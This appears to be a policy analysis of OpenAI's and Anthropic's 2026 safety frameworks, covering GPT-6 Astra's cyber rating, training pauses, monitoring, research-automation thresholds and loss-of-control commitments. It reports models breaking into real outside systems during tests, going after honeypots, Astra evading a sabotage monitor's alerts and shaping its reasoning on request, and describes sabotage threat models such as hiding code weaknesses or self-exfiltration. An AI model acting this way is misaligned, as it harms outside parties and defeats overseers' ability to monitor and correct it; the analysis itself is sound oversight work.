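The most striking of these measures was the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing at "Critical". OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Together, these statements suggest that the threshold caused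 the pause.

OpenAI's slowdown was already under way when the company reached its conclusion about Astra, so that finding cannot have started it, though it may have prolonged it. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says that OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training infrastructure. OpenAI staff also told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". According to Axios, they described the slowdown earlier in the week of the Astra announcement. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only on 6 August, the night before that announcement.

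eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* also argued that the pause was narrower than the word implies, because it covered one kind of training on one group of models. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. On 7 August it paused only activities that did not yet meet its stricter controls, and eleven days later some Astra training and evaluation was running while a "significant number of workloads" remained paused.

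Whether that satisfied the framework depends on how one reads its text. The halt applies until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, so the company could argue that work under the new controls was allowed as soon as it had written them down. It could also argue that the halt did not apply in August, because it formally designated Astra "Critical" only on 1 September, after most of the safeguards were in place. Either argument may be sound, but an outsider cannot tell from the public record whether the halt ever took effect, which is a serious weakness in the framework's most demanding promise.

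Other measures are easier to attribute to the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates the controls on training and testing that followed the break-in from those the company added soon afterwards because of Astra. The later controls included encryption for saved copies of the model, alignment tests that a version had to pass before staff could use it, and an initial period of restricted internal use.

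OpenAI expanded its monitoring for both reasons. After the incident, it began to require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. From 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Small detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, as under Anthropic's 2024 rule for biological thresholds, uncertainty is a reason not to proceed.

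OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Developers rarely quantify the resources a safeguard takes. OpenAI also said that securing its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

OpenAI's strongest evidence came from experiments in which its experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas or steer it. They gave the model source code, standard research tools and a goal, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours.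 In a separate experiment, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

The standard benchmarks were less informative. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed too recently for Astra to have learned about them. Astra did much better than Sol on these too, and also found two zero-days.

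The security company Irregular separately tested Astra on real software and hardware, where it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 percent with Sol to 39 percent with Astra, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

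OpenAI could have argued that this result fell short of the higher rating. The first condition requires exploits in *many* hardened systems, and OpenAI's own experts had described success against one browser and one operating system. Anthropic had reasoned in roughly that way in June about Mythos 5 and novel biological weapons. OpenAI chose the higher rating even though the case was close. By then it had already built most of the safeguards that the rating required, so the decision meant less new work than it would have in July.

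### The safeguards at release

OpenAI had two dangers to guard against at release. People could misuse Astra, or the model could attack something without anyone asking it to.

OpenAI tested for misuse with jailbreaks that sought help with forbidden cyber tasks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI chose prompts that had worked against earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so the improvement is probably not just memorisation. About one request in twelve still succeeded against the model alone, which is why OpenAI also runs classifiers on top. Four private firms tried to break the full set of protections and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and then worked to block them.

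OpenAI based a test for unprompted attacks on the Hugging Face incident. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag as bait, known as a honeypot, in the infrastructure surrounding the test, where a well-behaved model should not go. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the honeypot in about 56 percent of runs. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3 percent of runs.

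OpenAI says it did not train Astra on honeypots of this kind, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. It cautions that the test covers only two planted services and cannot show that Astra would respect every boundary. Soon afterwards, in an entry dated 28 September, the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reported that Astra engaged in simulated *supply-chain attacks* without permission more often than previous OpenAI models had. In these attacks, an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. The institute's result makes the zero in the honeypot test much less reassuring, though the two findings are compatible, since a model can learn to leave test machinery alone without learning to respect limits in general.

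OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than Sol's. When researchers told the models to shape their reasoning in a particular way, Astra did so 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent, for reasoning of similar length. When researchers told Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, it sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that pages the security team. OpenAI had made monitoring one of its main protections for Astra, even though the model was better than its predecessor at evading it.

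The public version came with limits on cyber work. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and wider access was to follow through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. When asked to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks in the ordinary setting and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. But Sol had completed only 5 percent in its ordinary setting, so the restriction on ordinary users was mostly an existing one, and the newer change was that vetted defenders had to wait. OpenAI also warned all customers that its monitors might stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to security.

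### Anthropic's incidents

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had tests that got out of control. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

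Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. It detected the incidents late and made the last disclosure six weeks after the first. At both companies, models got out of the test environment, where developers are supposed to watch them most closely, and no one stopped them in time.

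The AI Security Institute had a similar failure during a routine cyber evaluation, when agents took what it called sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Axios reported that most came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute is a government body with no product to sell, yet it made much the same mistake as the companies. This suggests that the failures came more from underestimating what the models could do than from commercial haste.

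Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing training. In August, after it had begun disclosing its own incidents, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies' incidents happened outside ordinary use, so the claim could be true of Claude in ordinary use and still not apply to Anthropic's incidents. Similarly, OpenAI's production safeguards might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in had they been in place.

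The contrast between the two companies is some evidence that OpenAI's commitment mattered. Both had models that broke into outside systems, but only OpenAI, whose framework still contained a duty to halt, paused. Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause in February and had no cyber threshold that applied. But the two cases are not closely comparable. OpenAI's agents had compromised the live service of a well-known company in its own industry, so OpenAI was under more pressure to be seen to respond.

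### Whether a delay of weeks was enough

The best outside evidence on Astra's abilities came three months after its release. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the one Mythos Preview had faced in April, and with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

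The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so the test does not show what a member of the public could do with Astra. The large gap it found between Astra and Sol still supports OpenAI's decision to put them in different categories. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

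OpenAI's delay was short for a model with these abilities. It released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out "Critical" ability, and two days after confirming it. Anthropic had made the public wait more than twice as long for a Mythos-class model, although it had no threshold to satisfy. But the length of the delay is a poor test of the framework, which requires adequate safeguards and sets no minimum wait. If the safeguards were adequate by 3 September, the framework did not require OpenAI to wait any longer.

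The framework therefore worked only if the safeguards were adequate, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were. It relied on a confidential report, and outsiders received a summary. OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for withholding some of the detail, which could help attackers, but the public must then rely mainly on the company's own tests. The outside evidence is mixed. The four firms that looked for jailbreaks found nothing serious, but the AI Security Institute found a worrying result on unprompted attacks.

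A few weeks can still be useful if defenders use them to repair flaws. OpenAI and Irregular reported the flaws Astra had found to the affected software makers. Competitors limit the time available, including those that publish open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. In July the AI Security Institute found that leading open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. The institute warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the more recent jumps. If the gap holds, though, safeguards on Astra can keep abilities like these out of general circulation for months, and a 27-day delay adds comparatively little.

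Even without a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI would probably have paused some training and tightened its security in the summer of 2026 because of Hugging Face. It might well have restricted Astra's cyber abilities too, since Anthropic had done the same with Mythos Preview without being obliged to. The threshold made the clearest difference on 7 August, when OpenAI published an unwelcome finding about an unreleased model and tied it to a written rule. After that, releasing Astra without new safeguards would have meant publicly breaking the rule. OpenAI now plans to revise the framework to cover training as well as release, but it is not yet clear whether the new version will keep the duty to halt.

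## Automated AI research and a threshold that became hard to rule out

The leading developers are trying to automate AI research, and OpenAI has set a date for doing so. Skill at virology or hacking, by contrast, is largely a by-product of making AI models more capable in general. OpenAI and Anthropic also track AI research automation as a possible source of catastrophe, so their thresholds have to limit something the companies want. Neither company has declared that a model crossed one of these thresholds, but Anthropic has found it steadily harder to show that its models fall short, and it has revised its threshold four times since adding it in October 2024.

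### Why faster AI research could be dangerous

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described three dangers of automated AI research. Very fast progress could upset the balance of power, for example by giving an authoritarian government a large lead in weapons and surveillance. Models that do much of the research might have dangerous goals and use new technology to pursue them. Faster AI research would also bring forward every other risk from AI, leaving less time to prepare.

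The third danger is a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces even better models. This loop might not accelerate out of control, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments and discoveries may become harder to make. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how likely the worst outcomes were. Still, the company's "best working guess" was that this threat was the most likely to transform the world, and it thought the stakes could be several times as high as those of any other risk in the report.

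thezvi considers even this too mild. In his view, AI systems that took over research could cause unlimited harm without having dangerous goals and without extreme speed, so nothing in particular has to go wrong first.

### Four revisions in 21 months

Anthropic's first policy had no threshold for AI research. The nearest equivalent covered a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company downgraded that to a checkpoint, which would prompt more testing but not stronger safeguards, and added a threshold for AI research. The table shows the wording of the research threshold over time, as given in the changelog to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on the company's policy page.

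| In force from | What a model had to be able to do |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Significantly advance AI development |
| 31 March 2025 | Lower level: fully automate entry-level AI research. Upper level: dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling |
| 24 February 2026 | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, with a test of whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
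| 2 April 2026 | The same, but the doubling now clearly meant progress in AI capabilities and not output per researcher |
| 8 July 2026 | The same, but the doubling had to appear in the overall pace of progress, not just in comparison with a world without AI tools |

*Effective scaling* combines growth in computing power with improvements in method. A method that gets the same result with a third of the computing power counts as a threefold increase.

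Either of two conditions meets the current threshold. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is that AI capabilities advance twice as fast as would have been expected, and twice as fast as their quickest pace over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. For the second condition, automation must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, and the trend must point to further acceleration.

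Doubling the overall pace of progress is a demanding test because it could require research to go three times as fast. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and methods also improve threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that pace means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). AI researchers mainly affect the methods. If computing power still grows only threefold, methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of improvement in one year.

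Anthropic regards the doubling as an early warning. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August risk report describes the real danger as a gain of 1,000 to 10 billion times within a year. At the example's rate of ninefold a year, that is about 3 to 10.5 years of progress. The lower end is not far above the two years of progress that would trigger the threshold, so the warning could come rather late.

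The July revision addressed a case in which AI prevents a slowdown. Suppose people working alone would have made half as much progress as the year before, and AI made up the difference. Progress would be twice what it would have been without AI, but no faster than the year before, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. The company reasons that a flat trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate.

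That makes sense if the danger is runaway progress, but less sense if the danger is models with bad goals, since researchers in this example would already depend on AI for half of their progress. Anthropic handles the second danger under a separate threshold. It also concedes that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The definition changed twice in the five months after the February rewrite, which supports this.

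### Opus 4.6 and the sabotage risk reports

AI R&D-4, the lower of Anthropic's levels from March 2025, was the first to cause difficulty. Once a model crossed it, the company had to make a written case that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them.

Anthropic practised writing such a case before its policy required one. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a pilot report on the company's models as of that summer, along with an internal review and a review by METR. They found a very low but not fully negligible risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) noted that the pilot had no force under the policy because Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

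When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a *sabotage risk report* for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the first of these on 10 February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic stated on its policy page that the model did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked.

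Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. A model that writes much of a developer's code could hide weaknesses in it for a later model to exploit. It could also corrupt the training data of its successors, deliberately do poor safety research or copy itself to outside computers.

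In its February risk report, Anthropic gave four main arguments that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to do these things. Experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. Tests of Opus 4.6 found no consistent dangerous goals. The model probably could not deceive those tests, and it had limited ability to plan without leaving a written trace or to complete long tasks reliably. Monitoring and security gave some further protection. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

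The last two parts depend on what the model cannot do, so the argument weakens as models improve. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents.

The sabotage report was a sensible response to an uncertain result. Anthropic did roughly what it would have had to do if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, so readers did not have to rely on the company's opinion about whether it had. Anthropic also gave its technical staff the passages it had removed from the public version and promised to share them with some outside reviewers. But writing a report is easy compared with withholding a model, and this one did not delay the release.

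Two weeks after publishing the report, Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold in version 3.0, a rewrite of the whole policy that it justified mainly by competition among developers. The remaining research threshold concerned the work of large teams, and Opus 4.6 was much further from reaching it. As with the insider footnote of May 2025 and the biological threshold of May 2026, Anthropic changed the wording when a model was close to it.

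Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to assess sabotage risk, under a separate threshold for models that have extensive access and some capacity to act on their own. Anthropic accepted that some of its models already met this threshold, and it now has to report on the risk every three to six months. Outsiders therefore have a firmer promise about sabotage, but Anthropic no longer has a threshold that would require it to tell them when a model could do a junior researcher's job.

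### The evidence that Opus 4.6 fell short

Anthropic published its evidence on research automation in the February risk report. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems, Opus 4.6 solved an average of about 21 of the 45 problems in the hard group. The company also used two in-house sets of research tasks. In the first, a model has to improve machine-learning code and train small models. Opus 4.6 came close to the maximum score on most of these tasks, so they could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

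The second set consisted partly of scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Its designer had chosen 0.6 as the score below which a model clearly fell short of an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The test could therefore no longer rule out that the model could do an entry-level researcher's job, although the score does not show that it could.

Anthropic also tried to measure acceleration directly by estimating how much more computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one, and comparing the results over time. Its best estimate was that exponential progress had been fairly steady for about a year, though it had little confidence in that estimate.

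Anthropic therefore relied mostly on a staff survey. It asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6, with better supporting software, would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them thought so. They described the model as powerful, but said it could not manage an ambiguous task for a week and did not know the organisation well enough to set priorities.

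In May 2026 METR published an outside assessment of this argument, and Anthropic gave it unpublished material for the work. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey gave much weaker support than the summary implied. Five of the 16 employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the actual question, so METR objected in the original version of its review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no".

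METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change an answer, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, contacting only those five is a problem because some employees may have misread the question in each direction. Checking only the worrying answers would correct mistakes that overstated the model's ability but not those that understated it.

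The answer options were a larger flaw. The lowest was a chance below 50 percent, so someone who thought replacement 45 percent likely had to give the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. Even if everyone had chosen that option, there could still have been a serious chance that the threshold was close. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would use their answers to decide whether to rule the threshold out, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought both statements might have nudged people towards reassuring answers.

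METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI affects their work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. Because those programmers overestimated AI's benefit, the trial is more a reason to distrust the survey's precision than to think that Anthropic's staff underrated Opus 4.6.

METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's inference that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of the work. METR also wanted Anthropic to justify its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

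METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence, months after release, of credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed based on the published evidence alone. Anthropic's conclusion was right, but some of the best evidence for it came only after the model's release.

One limitation of the review was that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it did not do so and removed nothing. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic has no veto over publication under the arrangement that brought METR staff to work inside the company starting in October 2026.

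The survey also shows why the April clarification of the threshold mattered. Employees estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, or a doubling. Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take version 3.0's test to mean doubling researchers' productivity. On that reading, the median estimate from its own staff put Opus 4.6 at the threshold. The company said it had always meant progress in AI capabilities, which is the more natural reading of the original wording. But its description of the change as minor is harder to accept, because the two readings led to different conclusions about a model it had already released.

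### The August report and Model 2

By August 2026 Anthropic had a stronger model that it was using only internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used Mythos 5 and this model, known only as Model 2, "heavily" for coding, generating data and autonomous tasks. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release. Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

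Anthropic had replaced some of its exhausted tests with CoBench, a set of problems that arose in its own work and that its staff had since solved. A model has to find the underlying cause of each problem. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent on the rest, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

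Model 2 looked much less impressive on a general index of ability, leading by only 1.5 points. thezvi equates that with about a month of normal progress and guesses that Anthropic built the model mainly for internal work. If so, ordinary releases would be a poor guide to how far research automation had advanced, because the most relevant model might never go on sale.

Anthropic's policy partly accounts for this. It requires the company to assess an internal model if the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those the company has already reported. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of that finding unless a regular report covers the model first. Anthropic decides what counts as significant, but the rule at least covers models that have no customers.

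Anthropic also reviewed Model 2 before making it widely available to staff, and began with a limited trial where it had better controls. thezvi welcomed this but noted that the review was much shorter than one for a public release and relied largely on discussions among senior people and on tests of earlier versions of the model.

According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic found that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's production systems. Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. It concluded that its models did not meet the research threshold and rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February. It was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases" in what models can do.

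In thezvi's account of the report, substantial numbers of engineers were also starting to say that a model might fully replace junior staff within several months. Anthropic had asked 16 people a similar question in February. Under the 2026 policy, such answers were useful background but triggered nothing, whereas under the 2025 policy they would have made it very hard for Anthropic to claim that its models were below AI R&D-4.

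### OpenAI's thresholds and its deadline

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" in AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have strong security against theft. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, indicated either by a research agent better than any human scientist or by model generations advancing in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months.

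That second sign of "Critical" would appear much later than Anthropic's doubling. A fivefold pace is well within the range that Anthropic describes as the danger itself, and OpenAI would require that pace to last for months. The first sign could appear sooner, but someone would have to judge that an agent had surpassed the best human scientists, and Anthropic's experience with the comparison to entry-level researchers shows how open to dispute such judgments are.

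When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rated the model "Critical" in cybersecurity but below "High" in self-improvement. OpenAI based the self-improvement rating on a set of tests introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol, after models came close to the maximum score on one of its older tests. The most realistic of these tests uses 41 faults from the company's own research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05 percent, equivalent to solving 32 of them. This was a meaningful improvement on Sol but below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" ability.

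The other tests cover narrower parts of the job. In one, a model must speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip. The best human solution cuts the training time by 72 percent. Astra did better than Sol, but OpenAI points out that success on this test does not show that a model could design and run training at full scale. In others, models write low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware or choose how to improve a partly trained model within five hours.

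These tests all measure skills that researchers use, while the "High" threshold describes a model's combined effect on everyone's work. A model could fail some of the tests and still meet the threshold, because one researcher can run many agents at once.

OpenAI wants models to do more of this work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It announced the intern in the same month as Astra's rating. The announcement and the rating are compatible, since an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer, but OpenAI was reporting success at automating research while reassuring the public that its newest model had not automated very much of it.

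The 2028 goal is harder to reconcile with the framework. An automated researcher would not have to be better than every human scientist, so it could in principle stay below "Critical". But OpenAI could run many copies of it day and night, which might soon produce the acceleration that the threshold describes. Meeting its own published target could therefore oblige OpenAI to halt development, as the framework requires at "Critical".

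### Whether a company can limit what it is trying to build

Limits on internal research are harder to observe than limits on products, because no customer is affected. If a developer barred a model from running experiments, or allowed it to and then changed the threshold, only its staff would see the effect. The company also owns the tests, employs the people who answer the surveys and benefits if the model does more work.

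Outside review could make up for some of this, but Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only after Anthropic has judged that a model crosses the research threshold, which is the decision that most needs checking. Even then, the review is compulsory only if the public version of the report covering that model leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to demand a review at any time. It did not do so for the August report.

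Anthropic's planned response to crossing the threshold is also mild compared with the risks it describes. It plans to carry out ambitious research into security, log all important AI development and have AI search the logs for trouble, assess its models' behaviour more thoroughly, get better at finding jailbreaks, and publish its progress. thezvi argues that even complete success would not address several of the company's own concerns, including concentrated power and progress too fast for society to handle. None of these measures slows research down. The policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in some circumstances, which depend on what its competitors are doing.

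Anthropic argues that stopping on its own would not make the world safer. In February it said that its continued work passes a cost-benefit test because being a leading developer allows it to make safety measures practical, inform the public and do research that others can use. It also says that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced. In August it acknowledged that its work also speeds up the field, because rivals copy its models' abilities, use Claude in their own development and learn from its research. thezvi gives the company some credit for its example but says that it obviously cannot be objective about whether its existence is a net benefit.

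OpenAI has put less emphasis on competitors and more on preparation. It describes its framework as a guide for recognising progress and planning what to do as dangerous abilities emerge, including self-improvement. On this view, OpenAI can consistently build an automated researcher and set a limit on it, provided that the safeguards are ready in time. Astra is a partial precedent, because OpenAI strengthened its controls before releasing a model that it rated "Critical" for hacking. But it was responding to an outside break-in, and it could show vetted testers and security firms what it had built. OpenAI would face much less outside pressure over a research agent that stayed inside the company.

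A limit can be credible even when the company wants the capabilities beyond it, if outsiders can see what triggers the limit and how the company responds. METR recommends tracking indicators such as spending on AI research and how much computing power a given result requires, which are harder to explain away than survey results. Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences. Its policy had an earlier threshold, a test for entry-level research, until Anthropic removed it in February 2026.

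## Autonomy and loss of control

Loss of control is the danger that people will no longer be able to direct, correct or shut down an AI system. OpenAI named this danger early and in 2023 promised a large share of its computing power to research on preventing it. The risk depends heavily on *autonomy*, a model's ability to pursue a goal through many steps without human direction, which developers have struggled to test. OpenAI at first set a threshold for autonomy that could stop development, then moved most of the autonomy category to a list of topics for further study. It kept one firm rule, and in February 2026 the company and its critics disagreed about whether that rule applied to a new model.

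### The promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI warned in *Introducing Superalignment* that AI much smarter than people "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and that it might arrive before 2030. The company admitted that it did not know how to control such a system, because its training methods relied on human supervision and people could not reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. It gave a new team, Superalignment, four years to solve the problem, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human researcher in the field, test it thoroughly, and then run it at very large scale to do much of the remaining research.

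OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *Compute* means computing power, which in practice is time on specialised chips. The pledge had an amount, a purpose and a period, so it was far more concrete than the one-sentence extinction statement Sam Altman had signed five weeks earlier.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. OpenAI said it was redistributing the work among other teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

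In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman then returned. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. On either account, the team depended on Sutskever's influence to get its share, because OpenAI had no procedure for delivering it automatically.

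*OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker report that the team actually had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute, according to four people who worked on or closely with the team. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it was saving better hardware for profitable work.

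OpenAI's main defence is that it never promised the compute to one team. In a 2024 letter, Brian Schatz and four other US senators asked the company how it was honouring the pledge and, if it did not intend to, what percentage of its compute it was devoting to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years, NDTV reported. Altman added on 1 August that the 20 percent was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

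The original 2023 announcement partly supports him. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many others to contribute. However, it also said the purpose was to align superintelligence, and described this as additional to its existing work on misuse, bias and other problems with current products. If the company now counts all safety work, it can reach 20 percent much more easily. That total could include filters that stop ChatGPT from helping fraudsters, which do little to align superintelligence.

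The schedule was even less clear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last schedule, the amount The New Yorker reported would have been roughly on track, and OpenAI would have until July 2027 to provide the rest. So it is hard to prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise, even though the team clearly did not get what most readers of the announcement would have expected. To make the pledge checkable, OpenAI would have had to define which work counted, set yearly amounts and publish its spending.

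Although vague, the promise helped OpenAI retain staff well before the company had to deliver on it. Leike told The New Yorker that "it was a pretty effective retention tool".

### How autonomy lost its threshold

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed "model autonomy" as one of four risk categories the company would score, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI described autonomy as a prerequisite for a model to copy itself out of the company's systems, gather resources or improve itself. The company would not release a model that still scored "high" after safeguards, or further develop one that still scored "critical".

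In April 2025 OpenAI split the category up.

| Ability | Treatment from December 2023 | Treatment from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing AI research without people | "Critical" autonomy, which rules out further development | A tracked category of its own, with a halt at "Critical" |
| Surviving and copying itself in the outside world | "Critical" autonomy, which rules out further development | A research category, which OpenAI might later turn into a tracked one |
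| Escaping from OpenAI's systems under current security | "Critical" autonomy, which rules out further development | No threshold of its own |
| Carrying out a long series of harmful actions without direction | No separate entry, though "medium" autonomy covered chains of simpler actions | A research category called Long-range Autonomy |

OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that the demoted risks could still cause severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. It explained in the framework itself that its account of how these harms would happen was not yet mature enough. It promised to work on better tests and to share summaries of its findings where feasible.

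This change weakened the commitment considerably. Under the old framework, a model that could escape and support itself would have forced OpenAI to stop developing it, at least until safeguards lowered its score. Under the new one, OpenAI said it would respond to self-replication by starting to treat it as a tracked category, which means setting the threshold and its consequences after the ability has become a concern. OpenAI therefore moved from the third of the five steps back to the second.

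The research categories in OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework attracted little notice at the time. Even *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary with many criticisms of the new version, listed them under "Noncentral stuff".

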